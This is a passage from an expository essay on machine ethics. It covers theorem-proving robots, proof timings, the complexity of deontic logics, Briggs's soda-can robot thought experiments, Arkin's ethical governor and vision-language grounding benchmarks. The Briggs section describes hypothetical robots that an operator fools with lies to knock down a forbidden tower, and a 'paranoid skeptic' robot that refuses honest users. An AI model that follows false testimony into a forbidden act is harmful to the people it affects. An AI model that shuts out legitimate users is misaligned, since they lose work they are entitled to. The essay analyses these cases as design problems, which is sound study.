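For F2, the formula adds the utilities of the fluents the action starts and subtracts those of the fluents it ends. If preventing a death counts as ending one, both actions score −1 for P3 and +2 for P1 and P2 at every moment up to the horizon. The threshold is 0.5, so both pass.

Since death counts are whole numbers, this threshold requires only that an action save more people than it kills. Killing 100 people to save 101 would pass, although the doctrine requires the benefit to significantly outweigh the harm. The designers could choose a higher threshold, but the total grows with every moment the formula counts, so the action would still pass with a long enough time horizon.

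The intention in F3a comes from an axiom. The designers tell the agent that it ought to keep P1 and P2 alive, and the calculus turns an obligation the agent believes it has into an intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred to derive this obligation from more basic premises, but they kept it as an axiom because the human subjects had also received an explicit instruction to save the pair.

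F4 depends on a definition of "means". The program tests whether one effect is a means to another by deleting every axiom that mentions the people or things involved in the first effect and checking whether the second still occurs. If P3 is removed from the switch scenario, the trolley still turns onto track 2 and the other two survive, so P3's death is a side effect. If P3 is removed from the push scenario, nothing stops the trolley, so P3's death is a means. F4 is the only condition on which the two scenarios differ.

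Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves call the definition "far from perfect", and it gives odd results when the same object takes part in both effects. In their example, a bat breaks a window, and deleting the window makes it impossible for the window to break. Medicine has many cases like this. Suppose a painkiller first makes the hospital patient H2 drowsy and then relieves the pain, and the designers have recorded drowsiness as a harm. Both effects involve H2, so deleting H2 also removes the relief. The drowsiness then counts as a means to the relief, and F4 forbids the painkiller.

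Govindarajulu and Bringsjord include the idea behind F5 in their informal statement of the doctrine and note that earlier rigorous treatments had not discussed it. They left it out of the formal version because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which they describe as computationally hard. The published times therefore exclude the condition they expected to be hardest to automate.

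### The published times

The program had 39 formulas to work with in the switch scenario and 38 in the push scenario.

| Task | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Checking F1, F3a and F3b | 0.57 s for both scenarios together | |

The times add up to 4.225 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 59 metres. But an agent would face only one scenario at a time. The switch scenario alone took between 2.2 and 2.8 seconds, depending on how much of the shared 0.57 seconds is counted towards it, and the car covers 31 to 38 metres in that time. This is too slow for an emergency on the road, but a robot deciding whether to bring a patient the next dose of medicine could easily wait that long.

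Simulating the events took 3.11 seconds, nearly three quarters of the total. The simulations calculate where the trolley is and what happens to the people on the tracks, and they supply the figures for F2. Checking permissions, intentions and means took the other quarter or so. A robot could leave the simulations to ordinary physics software, which might be much faster, but the prover would then have to take the software's output as an axiom.

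Checking F4 took about nine times as long for the switch as for the push, probably because the program can reject the push once it finds a single harm that serves as a means, but must rule out every pairing of a harm with a benefit before it can approve the switch. If so, a robot may need longer to approve an acceptable action than to reject a bad one.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not report which computer they used, how many times they ran each test, or how much the results varied. Readers therefore cannot tell from the paper alone how long the same proofs would take on a current machine. But they released the prover and all the axioms, so other researchers could rerun the scenarios.

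*Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), published by the same group two years later, gives further times for two sets of proofs about Robert, a guest at a dinner party. One set uses plain first-order logic to show that Robert's drink is an aperitif. The other concerns nested beliefs, including that Robert believes that his host believes that Robert believes the host is wealthy. One set took about 0.1 milliseconds and the other about 0.9 seconds. The paper gives the same figure number for both times, so it is unclear which time belongs to which set, but presumably the proofs about nested beliefs were slower, taking about 9,000 times as long.

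### How the prover works

The group's prover is called ShadowProver. Its designers wanted to use existing first-order provers, which are fast and well developed but cannot handle operators such as "believes" and "ought". They considered and rejected two simpler ways to do this.

One approach was to treat "believes" or "knows" as an ordinary predicate. This is the fastest option, but it leads to contradictions like the one about the investigator who does not know that Moe is the killer. The other approach was to write out all the proof rules of the richer logic as first-order axioms, so that the first-order prover reasons about proofs in that logic. This gives correct answers, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say it can be "excruciatingly slow".

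ShadowProver instead alternates between the two kinds of reasoning. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, illustrate the prover with an example that has two assumptions:

1. B(John, happy)
2. B(John, smiling)

The goal is to prove B(John, happy ∧ smiling), that John believes he is both.

The program first replaces each belief formula with a single symbol, called its "shadow", for example p for line 1, q for line 2 and r for the goal. The first-order prover then checks whether r follows from p and q, but r does not follow, because the shadows leave out what the beliefs are about.

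Next, the program applies the rules for belief. It uses the first-order prover to check whether "happy and smiling" follows from the contents of John's beliefs, "happy" and "smiling", and it does. Agents in this logic believe whatever follows from their beliefs, so the program can add B(John, happy ∧ smiling) as line 3. When it replaces the formulas with symbols again, line 3 and the goal both become r, which completes the proof.

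Shadowing also prevents the mistake about Moe. It replaces "The investigator knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" with a single symbol, which contains no name for the first-order prover to swap.

Govindarajulu and colleagues present this only as a sketch of an algorithm, for a smaller logic with belief, obligation and goals. They had not yet proved that it is sound (it never proves something that does not follow) or complete (it finds a proof whenever one exists). They also could not compare its speed directly with that of other provers, because no similar system existed for DCEC, the group's full logic, but they planned to pick out parts of the logic that would allow such comparisons. The software had come out in 2017 under the title *ShadowProver: A Fast and Exact Prover for Higher-order Modal Logic*, so the evidence for "fast" and "exact" was still incomplete two years later.

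The sketch assumes that the first-order prover always returns either a proof or "fail". But first-order logic is only semi-decidable, so any working version needs a time limit.

### The price of a richer logic

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. They usually call a problem tractable if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Exponential growth is much faster, which the philosopher Jakob Stenseke illustrates in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* with someone choosing the best possible salad from a bar with 30 ingredients. There are more than a billion combinations, and imagining the taste of each one, at one per second, would take about 34 years.

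His survey of logics shows how the difficulty rises as a logic becomes able to express more:

| Logic | What it adds | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" | NP-complete |
| Modal logic | operators such as "necessarily" or "knows" | PSPACE-complete in most standard systems |
| Modal logic with common knowledge | what everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on | EXPTIME-complete |
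| First-order logic | predicates and quantifiers | semi-decidable |

A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a solution in every case. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. For an EXPTIME-complete problem, no method can keep the number of steps within a fixed power of the problem's size in every case. All three kinds are decidable, so a program can always give an answer if it runs for long enough. DCEC combines the last two rows, since it includes both common knowledge and all of first-order logic, and a program for it is not guaranteed to give an answer however long it runs.

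Bringsjord and colleagues chose a decidable logic of "seeing to it that" for the hospital robots, but Stenseke cites a proof that another fragment of this family, on which some deontic versions depend, is undecidable. He also points out that an ordinary moral question can be computationally demanding to express, such as whether, given all the facts, possible actions and obligations, there is an action that violates no obligation. A proof-checked robot would need to solve a problem like this whenever it searches for an acceptable action.

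These results describe the worst case, and a typical case may be far easier. Stenseke mentions that a logic for reasoning about computer programs is EXPTIME-complete but still useful for verifying them. Knowing how hard a problem is can also help engineers find shortcuts that others have developed for problems of the same kind. But he concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that designers have to give up the best answer to get one in time.

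A simpler logic can be much faster. Stenseke describes a tractable deontic logic by Guido Governatori and colleagues, but it has no quantifiers and applies "obligatory" and "permitted" only to simple statements and their negations. Other researchers had already automated the doctrine of double effect with logic programming, a simpler technique. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord praise one of these systems but reject the approach, partly because the doctrine compares quantities of good and harm, which requires quantifiers. They also argue that simpler systems can become inconsistent when they represent knowledge and intention.

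Whether a robot needs the richer logic depends on the decisions it has to make. The trolley simulations do not settle this, because their main definition of "means" assumes that every object has only one name. The problem with Moe arose because he had two names, "Moe" and "the owner of the knife". A harder test would include a person the agent knows under two descriptions, and compare the answers and running times of both kinds of system.

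Moral theories also differ in how much computation they require, though researchers disagree about how. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, by Stenseke and Balkenius, mentions a 2005 analysis in which both duty-based and outcome-based ethics take exponential time in the worst case. Felix Lindner and colleagues later analysed action plans and found that two kinds of duty-based ethics take time proportional to the size of the problem, while utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. Because the 2005 analysis concerned single actions rather than plans, the results may not contradict each other directly. They suggest that the choice of ethical code can affect speed as well as behaviour.

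### When the time runs out

Designers who set a time limit also have to decide what the robot does when time runs out. They have two options, which fail in opposite ways.

Under the official rule of the Rensselaer method, the robot acts only if there is a proof that the action is permitted. If the search for a proof takes too long, the robot does nothing. In the switch scenario, P1 and P2 would then die, even though the doctrine allows the agent to save them. Consulting the overseers does not help, because the trolley keeps moving while they decide.

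The alternative is for the robot to act unless it has proved that the action is forbidden. Suppose the code forbids pushing P3, but the proof takes five seconds and the robot has a limit of three. The robot will push P3 because it can't finish the proof in time.

A shorter time limit makes a robot following the first rule more passive and one following the second more likely to do harm. If the prover is incomplete and misses a proof, the first robot may fail to help and the second may do something forbidden. If the prover is unsound and "proves" something false, the first robot may do something forbidden and the second may hold back for no reason.

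The two rules correspond to two meanings of "permitted", and Governatori's logic can express both. An action is weakly permitted if nothing explicitly prohibits it, and strongly permitted only if something explicitly permits it. Because the logic is tractable, a robot could often finish either test within its time limit. The choice between them would still matter for actions the code does not mention.

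F1 and F3b are tests of the second kind. An action passes F1 if the prover fails to find a prohibition, and passes F3b if the prover fails to find an intention to cause harm. If a search runs out of time and the program records this as a failure to find a proof, the action passes that test. The other conditions provide some protection because they require a successful proof. Even if the prover missed a rule against pushing people when checking F1, F4 would still block the push.

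This protection does not cover every kind of wrong. The utility function measures only deaths, so breaking a promise counts as having no bad effects. If breaking the promise saved somebody's life and the agent intended that, the act would pass every condition except possibly F1. If the program then missed the prohibition, the robot would break the promise.

To be certain that an action passes F1, the program has to establish that no proof of a prohibition exists. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues planned to do this with a model finder, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explicitly reject model-based reasoning for DCEC. The remaining option is to search until there is nothing left to try, and that search may never end. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that ShadowProver verified F1 and F3b but do not say whether its searches ended by themselves or reached a limit.

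There is also a discrepancy between F1 and its English explanation. In the preprint, the formula is

Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

Here Γ stands for the axioms and ⊬ means "there is no proof that". The O formula expresses a prohibition as an obligation not to perform action α. The English explanation, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord repeat in the conference version, is that the action "is not forbidden". Read literally, though, the formula requires that no proof exist that the action is not forbidden. An action that is provably not forbidden would fail, and a provably forbidden action would pass as long as the axioms were consistent.

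This looks like a typing error that the trolley simulations might not have revealed. An action passes both the printed test and the intended one if the axioms neither forbid it nor imply that it is free of prohibitions. The definition of "means" has a similar slip. According to the English explanation, the definition removes the axioms that mention the harmed person, but the printed formula, again read literally, removes all the others.

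F1 can be corrected in two ways. Removing the ¬ before O gives Γ ⊬ O(…), which allows an action if there is no proof that it is forbidden. This matches the pattern of F3b and is probably what the authors meant. Replacing ⊬ with ⊢, which means "there is a proof that", gives Γ ⊢ ¬O(…), so the robot needs a proof that the action is not forbidden.

The second correction would be safer when time is short, and it is closer to the official method. But the axioms would have to imply that some actions are not forbidden, and most codes list only duties and prohibitions. Designers could add an axiom that everything not on the list of prohibitions is allowed. That would make proofs easy to find but also allow anything the designers forgot to prohibit.

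### Can the proofs be made fast enough?

Bringsjord and colleagues first replied to the tractability objection with their 2006 estimate of at most four million formulas. The switch scenario had 39, about a hundred thousandth as many. If proof time grew in proportion to the number of formulas, a decision with four million would take about three days.

This calculation is very rough. The time might grow much less, because a good prover can ignore most of a hospital's floor plan when the question is about medicine. It could also grow much more, because the number of formulas is a poor measure of how hard the search is. For example, seven axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers are enough to make a logic undecidable.

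The 2006 estimate also assumed that designers would translate the deontic logic into first-order logic. Bringsjord and colleagues called this step "key" because it let them use the fastest provers. Their suggested translation turned obligations and logical connectives into terms and used a predicate to mark which formulas were theorems. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later found this type of translation accurate but slow. The estimate may therefore be reasonable for a first-order prover, but it doesn't show that a robot that reasons about beliefs and intentions will be fast enough.

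Reusable proof patterns are a more promising reply. In 2006 the group predicted that libraries of common ethical reasoning patterns would become as routine as ordinary programming libraries, and the 2017 paper recommends such patterns to save time. For example, both trolley scenarios use the same step from an obligation to an intention, so the prover would not have to derive it again. Patterns help the prover find proofs that exist, so they are less useful for F1 and F3b, where an acceptable action passes because no proof exists.

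The group also expected provers to keep improving. ShadowProver would benefit because it relies on a separate first-order prover, and Govindarajulu and colleagues planned to try others. Faster machines help less if the number of steps grows exponentially. A person who could judge a billion salads per second instead of one would finish Stenseke's 30 ingredients in about a second, but adding 30 more ingredients would make the search take more than 30 years again.

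Recent work has moved deontic logics, which deal with obligation and permission, into provers for higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as things. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) does this with a standard deontic logic, using the LogiKEy framework. In LogiKEy, researchers define what the operators mean and leave the proofs to existing tools, so they need neither predicates for belief nor a first-order copy of all the proof rules. They can also change the logic without building a new prover.

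*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) applies the same framework to parts of the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It also uses the framework for a logic of time, action and obligation from the same family as the hospital logic. The paper reports that the selected paragraphs could be represented adequately, but it describes some of the work as "challenging for model finders and automated theorem provers" and calls for experiments on how well automation performs as the studied contexts grow. This research makes deontic logics easier to build and compare, but it does not show that a robot could get an answer within a second or two. Running the 39 trolley formulas in one of these systems would be a useful comparison.

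Finding the proofs before the robot starts work could also save time. Overseers could work through likely situations and store the verdicts, so that the robot only has to look up the right one.

Stenseke and Balkenius measured how much computation a similar shortcut can save. They built a simulated environment with ten situations, each offering several actions with consequences worth between −40 and +40. One algorithm tried all the actions in a situation and, whenever the situation came up again, compared the results to find the best one. A second did the same at first but then stored the best action as a rule for that situation. Over 300 decisions, both arrived at the best actions, and the second used a twentieth as much computation as the first. A third accepted any action with a good enough result, which made it much faster than the first, but it did not always find the best one.

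The experiment measured steps in the algorithms, not seconds, and did not involve a prover. The algorithms learned by carrying out the actions, including the harmful ones, which would be unacceptable in a hospital. A proof-checked robot could avoid this because the prover can work out the consequences before the robot acts. Stenseke and Balkenius add that in real machines, ethical reasoning may require little computation compared with sensing and learning.

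Stored verdicts work well when the situations are few and predictable, such as the ten in the simulation. Guaranteeing that an agent will comply with the doctrine in all situations is harder. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord considered proving this, but the proof would require quantifying over formulas, which their version of DCEC does not support. Without such a proof, overseers have to list the situations one by one, and the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no fact that might matter, so twenty such facts produce more than a million.

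A compromise would be to prove general rules in advance, so that the robot only has to check whether a rule applies. For example, overseers could prove that diverting a trolley is acceptable whenever the other track has fewer people on it and their deaths would not help to stop the trolley. The robot would then compare two numbers and check the layout of the tracks, which takes almost no time if it can count the people correctly.

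## The soda-can robot: getting true premises from sensors and people

A robot whose rule depends on the number of people on a track has to count them first. Gordon Briggs argued in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012) that researchers in machine ethics had neglected this step. They had developed several ways for a robot to reason about a moral problem, but assumed the robot already had the relevant facts, such as whether a soldier was surrendering.

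Briggs, who worked at Tufts University, imagined a robot with a "black-box" ethical reasoner that always gives the right answer when given the right inputs. The robot would still have to produce those inputs from camera images, speech and background knowledge, and a mistake in producing them could make it act wrongly.

To keep the ethics trivial, Briggs gave the robot a single rule: it is unethical to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to the robot's operator. In the notation of the umbrella example, the rule is

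∀x (Tower(x) ∧ ¬Owns(operator, x) → O ¬KnockedDown(x))

The robot stands in a room with a few towers of different colours and knows who owns which colour. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent, and the others belong to the operator. Because the rule is so simple, any wrong behaviour must come from the way the robot forms its inputs. Briggs reports no trials with a real robot. He invented the failures, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

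### Consequences missing from the axioms

The first design, M1, refuses a direct order to knock down the red tower. It also obeys simple movement commands, such as "turn left" and "go straight". If the operator steers M1 in front of the tower and then orders it to go straight, it drives into the tower, because its designers never gave it a rule connecting the movement with the damage.

Adding that rule would be easy, but it would not cover a red tower hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower that topples onto the red one. The robot would need still more rules if it could also throw things, move towers or repaint them. M1 identifies owners by colour, so a dishonest operator might order it to paint the red tower green first.

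Even a complete list would cause trouble, because the robot would have to work through it. Briggs compares M1 with three robots in a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. R1 fails at its task because it misses an obvious implication of its action. Its successor, R1D1, works out implications but is too busy with irrelevant ones to finish the task. R2D1 also fails to finish, because it is too busy identifying the irrelevant implications and recording that it should ignore them.

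Dennett's story illustrates the frame problem in the broad sense, which is how to find the consequences that matter without examining all the others. Briggs gave the example of a military robot that computes millions of ways its operators could be misusing it when it should be defending them from an attack. He feared that such paralysis would turn decision-makers against ethical controls altogether.

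Logicians also use the name for the narrower problem of stating that an action leaves most things unchanged. Going straight changes the robot's position but not who owns the red tower, and logicians want to avoid writing a separate axiom for every fact that stays the same. The event calculus, the core of the Rensselaer group's DCEC, solves this with a general rule that a condition continues to hold until some event ends it.

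That rule does not help M1, because somebody still has to list which events end which conditions. It can also make an omission more dangerous. If no axiom connects driving forward with falling towers, the rule implies that the red tower will still be standing afterwards. A proof-checked robot that required a proof that no tower would fall could therefore find one and then knock the tower down.

### What the operator tells the robot

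The next designs accept information in ordinary language. Briggs called the first GI-1, short for "gullible idiot", because it treats everything the operator says as true. Designers of dialogue systems often assume that users are cooperative, which is reasonable for a system that books flights. GI-1 has the rule about driving into towers that was missing earlier, so it refuses to go straight. The operator then tells it that its sensor is faulty and that the tower in front of it is really green. GI-1 accepts this and drives into the red tower.

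GI-2 can test its own sensors, and it relies on them over the operator's word. After failing to trick GI-2 about the colour, the operator says that the former owner gave him the red tower just before the experiment. The sensors can't detect ownership, so no reading contradicts his claim, and GI-2 knocks the tower down.

The designers respond with GI/PS-1, where PS stands for "paranoid skeptic". This robot trusts the operator until it receives an unethical order, then believes nothing the operator says. The dishonest operator gives up, but honest users complain that the robot stops working. One of them had forgotten which tower was which and gave a forbidden order by accident. When he tried to explain the mistake, the robot did not believe him.

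Briggs concluded that the robot must be able to tell a deliberate violation from an accident. To do this, it needs to know whether the operator knows the rule, understands that the order will destroy the tower, and still wants the robot to obey. The robot could ask, pointing out that going straight would knock down the red tower. An honest operator will apologise and withdraw the order, but a dishonest one may lie again, so the robot would be judging the operator's honesty by the operator's own further statements. Briggs had no complete solution, but he pointed to research on doctors whose patients may be lying to obtain painkillers. In such cases, a doctor can infer possible explanations, such as ignorance or bad intent, and test them.

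DCEC has the vocabulary for this problem, and its rule about testimony is more cautious than GI-1. If the operator lies that the tower is green, the robot may conclude only that he believes it is, but that is false too. Perception is infallible in DCEC, so the calculus cannot represent a robot with a faulty camera.

A designer could let ownership change only through an entry in a register. The story about the gift would then no longer work on the robot, but the robot would also reject genuine gifts until someone updated the register, and its proofs would depend on the entries being accurate.

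### Where symbols get their meaning

Critics often conflate three problems under the word "grounding": what gives a symbol its meaning, how often a detector applies a predicate correctly, and whether anyone can build a detector for a morally loaded predicate.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wrote the classic statement of the problem of meaning in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. A computer manipulates symbols according to their shape. Looking up a definition of "tower" leads only to more symbols, such as "tall" and "stack", so definitions alone cannot connect any of them to the world. Harnad argued that a system needs sensorimotor capacity, the ability to recognize and handle the things its symbols are about. He proposed a stricter Turing test, in which a machine must match a human in dealing with objects as well as in conversation.

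In *People Are Infinitary Symbol Systems* (1993), published thirteen years before the hospital paper, Bringsjord agreed with Harnad that this was "a very serious problem". He understood the problem as how a machine could have genuine beliefs about objects outside itself. But he denied that sensorimotor capacity was necessary. He argued that we can easily imagine a person who loses all limbs and senses and goes on thinking, and that such an existence is therefore physically possible. Harnad replied that imagining this does not show that it is physically possible. Bringsjord was also inclined to believe that no machine, and perhaps nothing physical, would ever have genuine beliefs.

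The problem remains open. *Solving the symbol grounding problem* rejects all eight proposed solutions it assesses, arguing that each presupposes some of the meaning it sets out to explain. Bringsjord titled a 2015 article *The symbol grounding problem ... remains unsolved*. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025) applies Harnad's position to large language models, arguing that they succeed in conversation only because they draw on a vast store of text by people whose words are grounded.

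A proof-checked robot does not need a solution to Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Its defenders can accept that the robot has no genuine beliefs and that Owns(operator, x) means something only to the robot's designers. For the red tower's safety, it matters only that the robot has this formula among its axioms when, and only when, the operator owns the tower. Solving Harnad's problem would not make the robot accurate, since people know what "red" means and still misjudge colours in poor light.

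### How perceptual errors add up

Engineers can measure how accurate a detector is, and simple arithmetic shows what its errors do to a proof. Suppose that a proof uses ten premises from the robot's sensors, such as "this tower is green" and "nothing stands behind it", and that each is right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

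At least one premise is false in almost one case in five. A better prover cannot change this rate, because it works only with the premises it receives.

| Accuracy of each premise | All of 10 premises true | All of 120 premises true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | about 3 in a million |
| 98% | 82% | 9% |
| 99% | 90% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

Real errors are often not independent. A dirty lens may corrupt several premises at once, concentrating the errors in fewer decisions. If we don't assume independence, the probability that all ten premises are true is between 80 and 98 per cent. A false premise also need not lead to a wrong act, since a robot may mistake the colour of a tower and still be right to leave it alone. The 82 per cent therefore measures how often all the proof's premises are true, which guarantees its conclusion, rather than how often the robot behaves well.

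A dishonest operator like Briggs's makes false premises more likely, because he looks for whichever premise is easiest to falsify. The robot's own search for something to do can have a similar effect. If it considers 20 wrong actions, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of looking permissible because of a perceptual error, the chance that at least one looks permissible is about 33 per cent, and a robot that keeps searching will find it.

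A single accuracy figure can also hide the errors that matter most. If 10 soldiers in every 1,000 are surrendering, a detector that never reports a surrender is right 99 per cent of the time.

### Surrender as an input to Arkin's governor

It is hard to say what an accurate detector for a predicate such as "surrendering" would have to detect. A camera can measure the colour of a tower, but surrender depends on what a person intends and on signals whose meaning changes with the situation. A soldier with raised hands may be surrendering or climbing a wall.

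Under the principle of distinction in just war theory, combatants should not attack enemies who have clearly indicated that they want to surrender. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, argues that robots will struggle to recognize surrender because it is hard to form an accurate picture of the world from their sensors and because the signals depend on context.

Engineers could replace the word with things that a camera can detect, using an axiom such as

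HandsRaised(x) ∧ ¬Armed(x) → Surrendering(x)

The detector now has a definite task. But the axiom's writer has decided who counts as surrendering, and the definition leaves out a wounded soldier who cannot lift his arms. The engineers have turned part of the grounding problem into a choice of axioms, which a proof cannot justify. Other terms in the laws of war are no easier. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which gives an image classifier no positive feature to look for.

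The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons that needs inputs of this kind. It is a separate module that can veto any lethal action the control system proposes. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that researchers generally credit Arkin's team with the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine.

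The governor's evidential reasoner first turns sensor data and other information into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". The governor then compares these statements with prohibitions from the laws of war and obligations from the rules of engagement. It blocks any attack that violates a prohibition or that no obligation requires. If an attack passes both checks, the governor looks for the weapon and release position that would stop the target with the least collateral damage.

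In one simulated scenario, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The control system proposes an attack, and the governor blocks it because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, though the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

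The program applied its rules as intended in both scenarios. It did not have to identify the people at the funeral as soldiers rather than mourners, or determine which building was the hospital. Dennis and Fisher report that Arkin's team acknowledged accurate target discrimination as "a major assumption" of the research, and that the case studies supplied the appropriate information in advance. The design blocks an attack if the perceptual system's certainty about a target is too low, but this certainty is another input that has to be right. The governor's algorithm also reclassifies surrendered enemies as non-combatants, but neither scenario required the program to recognize a surrender.

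Dennis and Fisher found the same gap in other systems. Besides the weapons governor, they examined the GenEth program, the ETHAN system for ranking unmanned aircraft's plans in emergencies, and a later governor that monitors conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The published case studies for these systems used either very simple evidential reasoning or an oracle, a stand-in that gives the program the facts in the form it needs. Dennis and Fisher call this part of the field "particularly under-explored".

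Dennis and Fisher propose a central "arbiter" that would apply the ethical rules, using evidence from several reasoners that each specialize in one kind of concern, such as safety or privacy. No single method could cover every concern, because a simulation that predicts collisions, for example, is not effective for establishing a risk to someone's free will. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that this architecture does not by itself solve any of the problems they describe, but it does make clear that a proof about the arbiter would not establish how often the evidence is right.

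### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Robots can now use vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Designers no longer have to build a separate detector for each predicate. They can turn Holding(bowl) into the question "Is the agent holding a bowl?" and pass the answer to a program that reasons in symbols.

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The system attempted 75 tasks with coloured blocks and 75 in a simulated household. It solved 46 per cent of the block tasks but only 5 per cent of the household tasks, averaged over five openly available models and several ways of asking the questions.

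The accuracy of the answers explains much of the difference. With the blocks, the stronger models were almost perfect on predicates such as "on" and "left of". In the household, even the strongest were right less than 90 per cent of the time about whether something was open, reachable or next to something else. A single attempt at a household task can require up to 120 such answers, and one wrong answer can make it fail. The system also relied on the simulator for facts about anything out of view.

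The planner could reach a dead end when a model wrongly denied that the conditions for an action were met. If the model wrongly confirmed them, the robot kept attempting an impossible action, and the simulator rejected each attempt. A proof-checked robot would face both kinds of error, but nothing in a real room would stop it from acting on a false premise about who owns a tower.

Merler and colleagues also let the models choose actions directly, without symbols or a planner. This raised their success rate to 34 per cent on the household tasks but lowered it to 9 per cent on the block tasks. One model solved 24 per cent of the household tasks whether it was given the real images or blank ones, so the higher household score did not show that the models perceived the images better. Presumably the model could guess what to do from general knowledge about homes.

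Research on physical robots supports the same conclusion. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports that a vision-language model classified predicates much more accurately than the robots' planning success would suggest, partly because one wrong truth value can make a whole plan fail. *VLM-DEWM* (2026) describes what happens when an object slips from a manufacturing robot's gripper on the way to its destination. A model that sees only the current image cannot tell whether the robot has placed the object, dropped it or never picked it up. The models tested consistently mistook the slip for a successful placement and went on to the next step, which caused further failures. The robot needed a record of what it had been holding, not just a more accurate reading of the current image.

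Keeping the model's uncertainty can limit the damage. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, returned to the household tasks and removed the simulator's help with hidden objects. Their program reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "true" and "false" for each fact, and uses 50% if the model indicates that it cannot tell. It then collects the most likely situations until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, and looks for one plan that works in all of them. For example, if a bowl might be in a cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet first.

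They compared three methods, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Harder tasks need more actions but are not necessarily more complex.

| How the robot uses the model | Simple tasks solved | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the actions | 20.0% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| The model labels each fact true or false | 40.0% | 21.4% | 0% |
| The model gives each fact a probability | 86.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% |

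Azran and colleagues also prove that the plan covers the real situation if the robot's errors add up to less than the threshold. The error for each fact is the distance between the probability the robot assigns to it and its truth value, which is 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it does not. With a threshold of 0.9 and ten facts, each off by 0.02, the total is 0.2 and the guarantee applies. With a hundred such facts the total is 2, and the guarantee cannot apply at any threshold, because a threshold is a probability and cannot exceed 1. A single fact about which the robot is completely certain and wrong adds 1 to the total, which also removes the guarantee, though the plan might still succeed.

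Developers have released more capable models since these tests, so the success rates may already be out of date. But Merler and colleagues found little difference between GPT-4.1 and the later GPT-5.2. They also warn against taking strong results on their benchmark as evidence that such systems are ready for safety-critical use.

### Does every agent have this problem?

Defenders of proof-checked robots can reply that these problems are not unique to logic. Human soldiers misread surrenders, and nurses pick up the wrong bottle. A neural network trained to behave well also acts on input from its cameras. Briggs's argument supports this reply because it assumes a perfect ethical reasoner, however that reasoner works. He describes the remaining difficulties as longstanding problems of artificial intelligence in general, and sees nothing that makes them unsolvable in principle.

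Explicit premises make accidents easier to investigate. Investigators who find Owns(operator, red tower) among the robot's axioms can ask where the formula came from. This would be harder with a network that goes straight from images to actions.

This is a good answer to anyone who prefers a trained network to logic because logic depends on perception. It is less useful to someone who promises a guarantee, since nobody expects a guarantee from a nurse. Engineers measure a detector's accuracy by testing it, so trust in the robot's conduct rests partly on test results, which the Rensselaer group ranks below proof. Asking the overseers for the facts does not avoid the problem, because people also supply false premises, as happened with GI-1.

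The group can still offer a guarantee that holds if the premises about the situation are true. Engineers would need to measure how often a robot's premises are wrong to say how often it would meet that condition on a real ward. If the robot had to account for those errors in its reasoning, it would need a logic with degrees of belief.

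## The gun-locking proposal and the conflicting reports: reasoning from uncertain evidence

The Rensselaer group began publishing a logic with degrees of belief in 2017. In 2021 it published two papers in which an AI's evidence about people determines who lives. Only one of them uses degrees of belief, although the other needs them at least as much.

*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes that AI should guard guns. It reimagines the mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. In this version, an AI knows that the gunman has a rifle in his vehicle, and where and for what purposes he is allowed to use it. When he tries to use it in the car park, the AI rules out self-defence and locks the rifle. The AI has also alerted the Texas Rangers. If the gunman then attacks people with a knife, the Rangers are allowed to shoot him, and the AI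 guarding their guns lets them fire.

The group simulated two decisions. In the first, the AI has to prove that firing is forbidden. The authors hold that killing an innocent person is wrong because it cuts off every goal that person has, so their rule forbids preventing people from achieving their goals. The main steps are:

1. The gunman knows that a victim has a goal and intends to achieve it.
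2. He knows that the victim intends to do something that will achieve it unless he interferes.
3. He knows that firing would block the goal.
4. Firing would therefore prevent the victim from achieving the goal, so it is forbidden.
5. The prover cannot show that the doctrine of double effect overrides the prohibition, so the gun locks.

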